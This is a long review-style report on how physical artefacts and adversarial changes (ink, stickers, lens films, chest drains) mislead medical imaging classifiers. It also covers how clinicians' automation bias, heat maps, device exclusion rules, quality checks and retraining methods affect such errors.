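In a later study, *Impact of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Skin Imaging*, Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2025) tried three kinds of black-box attack and found that they reliably made skin models less accurate. But they used existing image collections, so the study does not show how a physical film affects a photograph. No published study seems to have repeated either physical experiment.

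### X-rays, scans and the retina

Outside dermatology, research on deliberate attacks is almost entirely digital. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) notes that tests on chest X-rays mostly use attacks defined directly on the image. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the interest in files to American healthcare data breaches, which exposed nearly 50 million patient records in 2022, often including images. It also cites attacks that cut a model's accuracy on brain tumours from 87% to below 12%.

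The usual mathematical definition of an attack also leaves physical changes out. In the survey by Dong and colleagues, an altered image is the original plus some added noise, and the noise may not exceed a small limit, written ε, so that people won't see it. Their survey concentrates on attacks that apply this limit to every pixel separately:

altered image = original image + noise, where no pixel changes by more than ε

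Suppose the limit ε is 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A dot of ink that darkens pale skin from 200 to 50 changes those pixels by 150, almost 19 times the limit, and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. The dot isn't an attack under this definition, although it may well change the model's answer. Results for small changes to every pixel are therefore weak evidence of how a model handles large changes to a few pixels.

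*Filtered-ViT* (2025), which proposes a defence against patches in images, argues that someone could make such patches physically and that they might pass for a scanner fault. This is plausible, but it is harder to do with X-rays than with photography. Ordinary pen ink barely shows on an X-ray, and there is no lens to cover with a sticker. An object has to absorb X-rays to affect the image, which is why radiographers ask patients to take off metal. In a CT scan, an object on the skin appears outside the body, although metal can cause streaks across the rest of the slice.

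The nearest physical test comes from airport-style security, where *X-Adv* (2023) reports that objects placed in luggage misled software on a commercial X-ray scanner. An added object is easier to hide in a bag than in a chest X-ray, because bags contain a jumble of overlapping things, while chests look much the same from person to person and radiologists know what belongs there. Physical tests of this kind on medical X-rays, CT, MRI, colonoscopy or pathology slides seem to be rare or absent.

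The film experiment is more relevant to retinal photography, because a retinal camera has a lens. Oda and Takemoto designed their patterns to allow for blur, unlike the sharp patches that Finlayson and colleagues pasted into image files, and the patterns still changed the answers of at least two apps. That makes it somewhat more believable that an ophthalmologist could mislead a program with a patch on the lens. But they would need the software to report disease in healthy eyes, and the film in the experiment mostly made disease harder to find.

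### Has anyone done it?

There seems to be no documented case of a patient or health worker altering skin, a specimen or a camera to mislead diagnostic AI. Oda and Takemoto list people who might do this, from patients avoiding the cost of a specialist to developers sabotaging a rival's app, but report no incident. Flinn also treats misuse only as a possibility.

It would be hard to prove that someone had deliberately misled the software. An investigator would have to show that someone made the alteration, that the person meant to influence the software, and that its answer would otherwise have been different. Thick make-up over a mole establishes only the first. The third requires a photograph of the same mole without make-up, taken at about the same time and run through the same version of the program.

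Home apps leave especially little evidence. The three apps in the film experiment generally don't let users save their pictures, and DermoApp analyses images on the phone without needing to store them. Once someone peels off the film, nothing shows it was there. Clinics have more evidence because they usually keep the photographs, and a film on a shared camera would give every patient's picture the same faint tint until someone removed it.

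The lack of known cases therefore doesn't show that nobody has tried, although few people would currently gain from trying. The number who would gain will grow if more insurers and clinics accept a program's answer without checking it.

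## Why clinicians may not notice

A doctor who looks at the image before acting on the software's answer could notice an ink ring or a film on the lens. Suppose a classifier labels a nevus "malignant" because of a purple ring beside it, and the case goes to a dermatologist. She may not see the ring, or may see it but have no reason to think it affects the software. She may doubt the answer but accept it anyway. In some services, nobody shows her the image. Telling her to look more carefully would help only if she had overlooked the ring.

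### Missing an object in plain view

People concentrating on one thing often miss another that seems obvious in hindsight. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research on doctors and nurses. In the best-known experiment, Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules (small growths). The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, though eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. All 25 participants without medical training missed it too.

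In a larger test, only 34 of 699 anaesthetists and trainees mentioned a gorilla's head hidden in the shadow of the heart on a chest X-ray. This result probably overstates how many people missed it, because the researchers asked for any comments on the case at the end of the survey, and some people may have seen an odd shape without reporting it.

Doctors also miss real disease in this way. In another experiment, 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and 33 did not report a large breast mass in the final scan. The radiologists were searching inside the chest wall, and the mass lay outside it. The metal letter on an X-ray and the edge of a dressing also tend to lie outside the area a doctor searches.

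Hults and colleagues doubt that all these results show inattentional blindness. A strict test needs an object that people have no reason to expect, and radiologists know they should watch for disease they were not asked about. Those who missed the breast mass may just have searched badly. The difference matters to a hospital because training can improve a search but may do little to help people notice something unexpected. It isn't clear that experience helps either. In the X-ray survey, 5.4% of doctors with up to five years of experience reported the gorilla, compared with 2.7% of those with 16 years or more, but these were only nine and two people, respectively. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) argues that expertise can make the blindness worse.

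A purple ring around a mole is much harder to miss than an image of a gorilla inserted into a stack of scans, because a dermoscopic picture shows little besides the mole and the ring. Clinicians are more likely to miss a change that is faint and covers the whole picture. *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable* describes its camera stickers as visually imperceptible, and a doctor who receives one slightly tinted photograph has no unaltered one to compare it with.

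### Seeing the ink and disregarding it

Dermatologists see ink and plasters every day, and intensive care doctors see drains and electrodes. They learn to ignore these things, which carry no information about the disease. Kügler and colleagues said that their painted dots and lines would not impair a dermatologist's diagnosis. They are probably right, but they report no test of dermatologists on the marked moles. A dermatologist who easily ignores a dot may not suspect that it can change a program's diagnosis.

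People examining a skin lesion may pay little attention to the skin around it, even though that area can strongly affect a model's output. Some evidence comes from *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), by Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and their co-authors. Their CNN relied more on the surrounding skin when it diagnosed actinic keratosis than when it diagnosed other conditions. This is reasonable, because the sunlight that causes actinic keratosis also damages the skin nearby. The researchers suspected that people miss this clue because they look only at the lesion. After they taught medical students to check the surrounding skin, correct diagnoses of the condition rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

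The software's answer also doesn't usually reveal the cause of a mistake. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (2026) followed 1,230 lesions that specialists saw after an AI assessment. The AI was highly sensitive to cancer, but its stated diagnosis matched the laboratory's in only 28.6% of cases. This mismatch is partly deliberate. A program that gives a lesion a 95% chance of being a nevus and a 5% chance of being a melanoma may report "melanoma" to be safe, and the dermatologist does not see the percentages.

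A dermatologist who works with such a program gets used to seeing harmless moles labelled "melanoma". If ink causes another false alarm, she will probably recognise the nevus, reassure the patient and assume that the program is set to flag doubtful cases. She makes the right decision without learning that the ink caused the error. The Heidelberg doctors noticed the problem because they had earlier pictures of the same moles without ink, but many clinics examine a mole only once.

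No one seems to have asked clinicians, in a published study, which objects in a picture they think could mislead software. Researchers could easily find out by showing dermatologists 20 photographs and asking them to circle anything outside the lesion that might change a program's answer.

### Accepting advice that looks wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice over contrary evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it, acting on incorrect advice and overlooking problems that the system failed to flag. A physical alteration could lead to either.

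Tschandl's team also tested what happens when the advice is wrong. They recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists, to diagnose dermoscopic images, first alone and then with the CNN's probabilities for seven conditions. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. In a further test with 155 of these readers, the team altered the display whenever the CNN was right, so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first. The median reader had gained 9.5% with the normal advice but lost 6.3% with the false advice. Readers at every level of experience were susceptible.

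Readers were more likely to change their diagnosis when the CNN gave its own choice a much higher probability than theirs. When experts disagreed with the CNN, they switched to a different diagnosis 29.8% of the time if they were confident in their own and 53.9% if they were not. Errors caused by ink could be especially persuasive, because ink may push a harmless mole's score close to the top of the scale. The errors in the experiment were also random, so some must have looked absurd, whereas a program misled by ink is more likely to mistake a mole for a melanoma, which a careful doctor would find easier to believe.

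The effect was larger in mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, with help from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table combines the study's results with the group sizes from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), an announcement by the Radiological Society of North America.

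| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so these figures don't show how much worse bad advice is than no advice. Part of the gap may come from good suggestions raising accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated and wrong in 12 of 40 cases. A system in real use should make fewer mistakes, but radiologists might then trust it more and follow a larger share of its wrong suggestions.

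The least experienced radiologists were the most likely to follow the system when it suggested too high a category. Ink would cause the same kind of error with a benign mole. A junior doctor can sensibly accept an answer she doubts if she thinks an unnecessary biopsy is safer than a missed cancer.

People, like machines, can defer to wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried. A program's wrong advice may therefore be as persuasive as a colleague's, even when the cause of the error wouldn't affect a colleague. For example, ink on a mole can mislead a program, but a colleague giving a second opinion would probably ignore it.

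### When a real product misses a cancer

Tschandl and Dratsch used invented AI errors, whereas *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) used real mistakes by a commercial program from Lunit. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without AI and then again with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the program had missed and 14 healthy cases that it had flagged.

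On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On the 14 false alarms, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so they judged these healthy cases more accurately even though the AI's advice was wrong. In one of these cases, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did with it, even though the program highlighted three areas. It scored them at 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and these low scores may have reassured the readers.

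In both groups of cases, the readers became more willing to call a mammogram normal. The program could have caused this, but the round with AI always came second, so the readers could also have changed between rounds for other reasons. A comparison group that read the cases twice without AI would show how much of the change was due to the program.

The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers the program missed, readers fixed their gaze on a point 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. That difference of about 6% seems too small to explain why sensitivity nearly halved. Many readers probably looked at the tumour but judged it differently with AI.

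Other eye-tracking research found a clearer change. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. According to RSNA, the 12 radiologists in that experiment read mammograms from 150 women and detected cancer more accurately with AI. But if the AI flags an object on the skin instead of the cancer, the radiologist may spend less time on the tissue where the cancer is.

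In two other experiments, wrong software output affected less experienced readers more. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries on 20 scans. When the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as entirely normal in seven of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the software. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of X-ray reading, wrong feedback reduced students' accuracy by 9.6%, compared with 4.8% for all participants.

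### Whether an explanation gives the error away

A doctor would have good reason to reject a program's answer if they could see that it was based on ink. In medical imaging, people usually try to show what an answer was based on with heat maps. The Heidelberg heat maps linked blue ink to false alarms, but the people reading them were researchers who already suspected the ink.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested heat maps on 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Participants saw two cases without AI, three with an ordinary model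 and three with a model that the researchers had biased. Half the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

| Help given | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73.0%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows an X-ray of a patient without pneumonia in which the biased model's map highlighted signs of age, such as bone density, outside the lungs. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway, although such maps should have been easy to reject. The maps recovered only about two of the 11 points of accuracy lost. That difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The maps may still have a useful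 benefit, but the experiment gives no good evidence of one.

A smaller experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, had a much better result. Six breast radiologists in Milan read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, and finally with AI and heat maps. Filippo Pesapane and his colleagues secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations one category up or down. When the AI's answer came first, the radiologists followed these wrong recommendations 36.1% of the time without heat maps and 17.8% with them.

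The Milan readers specialised in the images they were judging, whereas Jabbour's participants did not, so they may have been better at spotting a heat map that pointed to the wrong place. They also saw the maps in the last of three rounds, at least a month apart, and practice may have made them more sceptical. But how the errors were created may matter more. The Milan researchers changed the recommendation after the model had produced it, and if the heat map still came from the unchanged model, it may have pointed towards the right answer. A physical alteration makes the model itself err, so its map would reflect the mistake. Jabbour's experiment is closer to this situation.

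Heat maps add little even when the AI's advice is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), warns that a heat map shows which parts of an image a model relied on but not why, and can make a wrong answer more convincing. He advises radiologists to form their own opinion before they see the AI's answer, but his own experiment gives that advice little support. Radiologists followed a wrong recommendation in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first, and they still changed a correct judgement to match it in 33.9%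 of cases when they gave their own opinion first.

Another option is for the program to give no answer when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias but increased the number of missed cases. It also depends on the program's confidence being low when it is wrong, and if ink gives a nevus a very high score, the program will probably answer as usual.

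### When no clinician looks at the picture

Clinicians have no chance to notice a misleading image when software makes the decision alone, as some software already can. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist having to interpret them. In England, a benign result from DERM can end a patient's urgent referral, unless the service has a person check it.

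Errors are hard to count in cases that nobody reviews. The study of 1,230 skin lesions starts from patients who reached a specialist clinic after the AI assessment. False alarms are easier to count there because a dermatologist examines the lesion and a laboratory can confirm the diagnosis. A patient whom the software wrongly sent home might reach the clinic only months later, if at all, and by then nobody may think to check whether the original photograph contained a plaster or a smear.

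At home, the person holding the phone is often the only one who sees both the skin and the picture. She knows she put on sunscreen that morning, but she can't judge whether a mole is a melanoma or whether the app has made a mistake. Even when dermatologists support an app, as they do at SkinVision, they may not look at pictures the app rates as low-risk.

Tschandl and colleagues tested their CNN on 1,521 photographs of 596 suspicious spots, which 93 patients at high risk of skin cancer had taken themselves. The CNN's diagnosis was correct for 53.9% of these, compared with 76.2% of the carefully selected pictures. It still identified 95.2% of the patients who had skin cancer, but its specificity was only 59.2%. Likely reasons for the drop include poor picture quality and kinds of lesion that the CNN had not been trained on. The collection contained no melanomas, so the result doesn't show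 how often the CNN would miss the most dangerous skin cancer in a home photograph.

A clinician may also be present but unable to check the device's answer. *Man, Machine, or Both?* (2026) notes that in 2024 the FDA authorised the first AI device for detecting skin cancer in primary care, with a warning that there was little evidence about its sensitivity on darker skin. A family doctor using such a device sees the patient and can wipe off ink or cream, but she may be using it because she finds it hard to tell a melanoma from a nevus. If the device gives a wrong answer for a reason she doesn't know about, she is less able than a dermatologist to overrule it.

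### How often clinicians reject bad advice

Most of the experiments above include far more wrong advice than a doctor would meet in practice, and many readers still rejected it. The radiologists in Milan ignored nearly two-thirds of the false recommendations that came without a heat map. In Tschandl's experiment, confident experts kept their own diagnosis about 70% of the time when the CNN disagreed. Those experts gained nothing from the CNN on average, so the researchers suggest that an expert who feels sure should ignore it. That rule would protect an experienced dermatologist from a false alarm on an obviously harmless mole. It would protect beginners less, because they tended to accept contrary advice even when they felt sure.

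Two studies of pathologists suggest that harm from wrong AI advice is uncommon in ordinary work. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 5,264 AI-assisted diagnoses. Pathologists replaced a wrong diagnosis with a correct one in 477 of them, and abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in only 12. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour, and they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't change that rate, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

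Both rates are low partly because the AI was usually right. The relevant rate for an altered image is how often doctors accept the AI's wrong answer when they would have been right alone. In the lung trial, the AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 cases. The pathologist gave the same wrong answer in 93 of these, but had also been wrong without help in 81 of the 93. That leaves at most 39 cases in which the pathologist had been right alone, including 12 in which the pathologist gave the AI's wrong answer when assisted. Pathologists who had been right alone therefore followed the AI's error at least 31% of the time, close to the rate in Milan.

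So the low overall rate and the high rate among the AI's errors are consistent. A doctor who sometimes changes her mind to match a good program will correct many more mistakes than she makes. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), for example, AI support raised the accuracy of 41 clinicians from 69% to 80%. But the doctor learned to trust the program on ordinary pictures, and its record on those doesn't apply to a picture with ink in it. She would make an exception for that picture only if she knew that ink can mislead the program.

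In a clinic, doctors also have information that the experiments left out. A dermatologist can ask whether the mole has changed, feel it, clean the skin and take another photograph. Information alone may not be enough, because Jabbour's participants had symptoms and laboratory results and still lost 11 points of accuracy. Cleaning the skin and repeating the photograph protects better because it removes the cause of the error, but a dermatologist who reviews photographs remotely cannot do this.

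### An experiment nobody has run

No published study seems to have shown clinicians physically altered cases along with a model's answers for those cases. Existing experiments mostly change the advice and leave the image unchanged. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), for example, varied whether the AI advice it gave dermatologists about skin lesions was correct. Jabbour and colleagues came closest, because their biased model responded to something visible in the X-ray, but they did not alter the patient.

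The results of those experiments might not carry over to an inked mole. The dermatologist can see the ink that caused the error, so she might reject the answer more often than readers rejected invented advice. But she might also take the ink as a sign that a colleague was already suspicious of the mole, which would make a "malignant" answer more believable.

The Heidelberg photographs would suit a test of this, because Moleanalyzer pro has already classified each mole with and without ink. Each dermatologist would see a mole once, either clean or inked, with or without the program's classification, and decide whether to remove it. If inked moles led to more removals even without the classification, the ink would be influencing the dermatologists directly. If the increase appeared only when they saw the classification, they would be deferring to the program.

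After the last picture, the researchers could ask each dermatologist whether she noticed the ink and whether she thought it affected the program. Her answers would show whether she missed the mark, saw it but dismissed it, or suspected the program's answer was wrong but followed it anyway. The test would also need more melanomas than the Heidelberg set contains, including some that the program missed because of an alteration.

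## Preparation rules, image checks and retraining

The simplest way to stop surgical ink from misleading a classifier is to photograph the mole before anyone draws on the skin. This costs nothing and works for every colour of pen. If the patient arrives with marks on the skin, a nurse can often wipe them off, along with any cream or make-up. If the dermatologist wants a scale in the picture, the nurse can take one photograph with a ruler for the dermatologist and another without it for the software.

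Preparation rules work only if the person taking the picture follows them. The instructions for DERM let clinics authorise patients to take their own pictures, and Skin Analytics has published a separate guide for those patients, *Instructions For Use (For Patients)* (2026). A patient at home may not think of sunscreen as something on her skin, and no nurse is there to notice it. Nobody can wipe off a tattoo or a scar, and makers of skin cancer devices deal with such permanent changes mainly by telling users not to test the affected skin.

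### Skin that the devices exclude

The table compares the rules for four products. DermaSensor, a handheld device for American doctors who are not dermatologists, shines light into the lesion and measures the light that returns, while the other three analyse photographs. DermaSensor's rules come from its *Indications for use, contraindications, warnings, & precautions*. The rules for SkiniveMD, one of the apps in the camera film experiment, come from its maker, Skinive.

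| Product | Tattoos | Scars and earlier surgery | Things to remove first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERM | No lesions that a tattoo obscures | No lesions that a scar obscures or that a doctor has biopsied | Fluid, felt-tip marker, stickers, rulers |
| Moleanalyzer pro | None within 30 mm | Intact skin only | Any contamination or marking within 30 mm |
| SkiniveMD | None in the surrounding area | No recently injured skin, such as a biopsy site | Cream |
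| DermaSensor | Not tested | Not tested on or beside scars, or after a biopsy or surgery | Make-up, sunscreen, markings, iodine, oil |

Moleanalyzer pro and DERM have different rules on tattoos. If a mole sits in a clear gap in a large tattoo, Moleanalyzer pro's manual rules it out, but a user could read DERM's instructions as allowing it, because the tattoo does not obscure the lesion. Yet DERM uses the whole picture, including the tattoo. Skin Analytics also tells users to keep "external objects or markers" out of the image, and a nurse would have to decide whether a tattoo counts as one.

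Buyers may not see these limits. NICE's *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions selected for referral* (2023) summarised DERM and Moleanalyzer pro for an assessment of skin cancer AI. It listed hair, sunburn and eczema among Moleanalyzer pro's exclusions but did not mention tattoos or ink, which FotoFinder's 2024 manual rules out.

An exclusion can mean that nobody has tested the device on that kind of skin, not that the maker has found errors there. DermaSensor lists no known contraindications and puts tattoos and scars among the conditions in which nobody has assessed the device. It might work well on a scar or fail badly.

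In England, people excluded by the rules can still see a dermatologist, but their diagnosis takes longer. According to NICE, urgent cases of suspected skin cancer make up about 60% of the roughly 1.2 million referrals to British dermatologists each year. For every 1% of these cases that a device excludes, dermatologists would assess about 7,200 people a year in the usual way. Someone who relies on a phone app because there is no dermatologist nearby doesn't have that option.

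Several exclusions can apply to the same patient. DERM's instructions exclude palms, soles, ulcerated lesions and patients under 18, and advise caution on the two darkest of the six standard skin types. Skinive excludes heavily pigmented skin. Excluding biopsied lesions also rules out moles that have regrown in a scar, which even dermatologists can mistake for melanoma.

Exclusions can also prevent anyone from finding out whether they are necessary. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* explains that NICE has conditionally recommended DERM for three years while the health service gathers more evidence. If clinics follow the instructions during that time, they will not submit moles obscured by tattoos, so the evidence will not cover them. A clinic could fill this gap by running DERM on such moles without showing the dermatologist the result, then comparing it with the dermatologist's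 decision.

### What an image check can catch

Software can enforce some rules by checking a picture before it reaches the diagnostic model. One kind of check, used by DERM, measures general properties such as sharpness and brightness. Another detects a particular object, such as a ruler, after training on pictures with and without one. With either kind, the software can reject the picture, request another or send the case to a person.

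Even a basic check makes mistakes. According to Skin Analytics' 2025 instructions, since replaced, DERM occasionally rejected good pictures. Pictures of some lesions, such as those on the tip of an ear, might never pass because the camera could not focus on the whole lesion. DERM also could not tell whether a picture showed the whole lesion.

In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) describe AutoQC, a free program that developers can use to clean up a collection of chest X-rays before training a model. They built and tested it with X-rays from 39 centres in seven countries. The program standardises brightness and contrast, removes text and other annotations, crops each image, and scores its quality. Depending on the settings, it then excludes unsuitable images or marks them for a person to review.

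The quality score caught 34.0% of the poor images and wrongly flagged only 3.3% of the good ones. Most of the misses were images with scratches or missing pixels, which were common in one of the test collections. With those images excluded, the score caught all the others, including images with blur, low contrast or wide empty borders. The score was nearly useless on flaws it could not measure, so its overall success rate depends heavily on which flaws a hospital's images have.

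A stricter check rejects more good pictures. Suppose a skin clinic takes 1,000 photographs, 50 of them contain an artefact, and 10 of those artefacts would change the classifier's answer from right to wrong. In the table, the lenient check has AutoQC's error rates and the strict check has invented rates.

| Check | Artefacts caught, of 50 | Clean pictures refused, of 950 | Wrong answers prevented, of 10 |
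|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (catches 34%, refuses 3.3% of clean pictures) | 17 | 31 | 3 |
| Strict (catches 90%, refuses 20% of clean pictures) | 45 | 190 | 9 |

The strict check rejects 159 more clean pictures to prevent about six more wrong answers. That may be worthwhile if a nurse can take another photograph in a few seconds, but not if each rejection means a new appointment. The check also affects some patients more than others. Someone with a mole on the tip of an ear, for example, may have every picture rejected. Sending rejected cases to a dermatologist protects these patients, but an app that only shows an error message may leave them without an assessment.

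Checks for particular objects can be very accurate on images like those they were trained on, but less accurate on images from elsewhere. Bissoto and colleagues trained a separate CNN to detect each of the seven artefacts they had labelled in skin images. On new images from the same collection, the AUC was 0.978 for ink and 0.982 for rulers, but on a different collection, the teaching atlas, it fell to 0.757 and 0.703 respectively. A clinic with a different dermoscope or brand of pen could see a similar drop, so it would need to test the check on its own images.

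*Towards Automated Quality Assurance* (2026) reports that staff still mostly check X-rays by eye after taking them. An automatic warning while the patient is still in the room would make it easier to correct a rotated position or remove a necklace. Some diagnostic programs already check images themselves. *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation* describes one that detects enlarged hearts and uses two CNNs to keep unsuitable X-rays out of the analysis.

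However, no quality check solves the chest drain problem, because an X-ray with a drain can be sharp, well exposed and correctly positioned. Refusing it would deny a very ill patient a reading because of needed treatment, so in such cases the model itself has to change.

### Removing the background

In Heidelberg, cropping the ink out by hand eliminated most of the false alarms. *Skin Deep Unlearning* points out that this takes an experienced dermatologist's time, because careless cropping can remove important information. The automatic alternative is segmentation, in which a program traces the lesion's outline and removes everything outside it. Maron, Hekler and colleagues investigated this approach in *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification*.

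Removing the background also removes real evidence, such as sun damage in the surrounding skin. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced the surrounding skin with an average background, their CNN's AUC fell by 0.048 on ordinary images from the ISIC archive and by 0.064 on the teaching atlas. Part of the larger drop may come from errors in the atlas's lesion outlines, which a program had drawn, while people had checked the outlines for the ISIC images.

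Segmentation also can't help with hair, bubbles or tattoo ink that lies across the mole. Artefacts can even make it fail. If a program marks a ring of ink as the edge of the lesion, it will keep the ink and everything inside it.

### Painting over artefacts

A developer can remove only the artefact instead of the whole background and fill the gap with artificial skin or tissue, a technique called inpainting. AutoQC does this to text annotations on X-rays. In tests, it removed all the annotations from 88.5% of images. Another 8.9% had none, and some or all of the annotations remained in the rest.

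In about 0.5% of images, AutoQC wrongly painted over part of the lungs because of jewellery or metal on clothing. This error could matter more than a leftover letter, because an invented patch of healthy lung might cover a small tumour. It is therefore safest to use inpainting only on training images, where one bad image among thousands does little harm, and to leave the patient's own X-ray unchanged.

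Nauta and colleagues used inpainting in this way to correct their skin cancer model, which had learned to treat coloured patches as a sign of a benign mole. A program outlined the patches in the training images but sometimes missed their edges. The inpainting model might have used the leftover colour to rebuild the patch, so the researchers enlarged the outlines before filling them with skin. They then trained a new classifier on the corrected images.

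On the 361 malignant test images, the original classifier flagged about 320 without patches and 69 with them. The retrained classifier flagged about 303 without patches and 185 with them, which is 17 fewer cancers without patches and 116 more with them. At those rates, the retrained classifier would find more cancers in a clinic only if more than about 13% of the cancers had a patch beside them.

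The threshold may partly explain the missed cancers. The retrained classifier also cleared more of the benign images without patches, 58.6% compared with 53.7%. A developer could lower its threshold to catch some of the missed cancers, but this would produce more false alarms. The two classifiers were about equally good overall on ordinary images, so the correction probably did less harm than the 17 missed cancers suggest.

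Retraining only partly corrected the problem, since a patch beside a cancer still reduced sensitivity from 83.9% to 51.2%. The researchers also painted over random areas as a check, and in a few images, covering a ruler lowered the score. The model had probably learned from its training images to associate rulers with cancer, another shortcut that removing the patches did not address.

### Training a model to ignore ink

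Unlearning changes how the model learns from the images without altering the images themselves. The developer labels each training image for the artefact, for example as "ink" or "no ink", and adds a small second classifier that is trained to detect ink from the features the main model has extracted. Training then adjusts those features to remove information about ink while keeping what the main model needs to find melanoma.

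A method called Turning a Blind Eye does this by alternating between two steps. It trains the ink detector to be as accurate as possible, then adjusts the main model to reduce both its errors on melanoma and a quantity called the confusion loss. With two possible answers, the formula is:

confusion loss = −½ ln(probability of ink) − ½ ln(probability of no ink)

If the detector is 99% sure that there is ink, the loss is about 2.31. If it gives each answer a 50% chance, the loss is 0.69, the lowest possible value. Reducing the loss therefore pushes the model towards features that let the detector do no better than chance. Another method, Learning Not to Learn, reverses the corrections that would normally help the model detect ink. The two methods can be combined.

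For *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei tested all three versions on the Heidelberg lesions. They could not train the commercial product, so they recreated its problem in their own model. They removed benign images with ink from the training set and added extra copies of melanoma images with ink. They did the same with rulers, and pasted rulers onto the Heidelberg images for the test.

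| Training method | AUC, clean skin | AUC, with ink | AUC, no ruler | AUC, with ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Combination | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

Learning Not to Learn worked best for ink. Of the 2,461 pairings of a melanoma with a nevus, the ordinary model ranked about 241 in the wrong order when ink was present, and the corrected model about 106. The correction did not measurably worsen performance on clean skin. But the same method was the weakest for rulers, so a developer could not assume that what works for one artefact will work for another.

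These results are encouraging, but the researchers had created the fault themselves and knew what caused it. Nobody outside FotoFinder knows why ink raised Moleanalyzer pro's scores. If ink raises scores because it looks like a blue-white veil, a model that learns to ignore ink might also become worse at recognising that warning sign. The AUC also doesn't show how many nevi would still cause a false alarm at the clinic's threshold.

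Bissoto and colleagues got a more disappointing result when they tried to make a model unlearn seven artefacts at once, using the Learning Not to Learn method. They tested it on their trap sets, in which the test images reverse the link between artefacts and diagnosis found in training. The table gives the results for the smaller of their two networks.

| Training method | AUC, trap set | AUC, teaching atlas |
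|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.447 | 0.722 |
| Unlearning seven artefacts | 0.514 | 0.760 |
| Average background | 0.624 | 0.705 |

Unlearning improved both results, but the network's performance on the trap set was still close to chance. Replacing the background helped more on the trap set but made the network slightly worse on the atlas. A larger training set and more complex artefact detectors did not help. The researchers concluded that debiasing methods were not ready to solve the problem.

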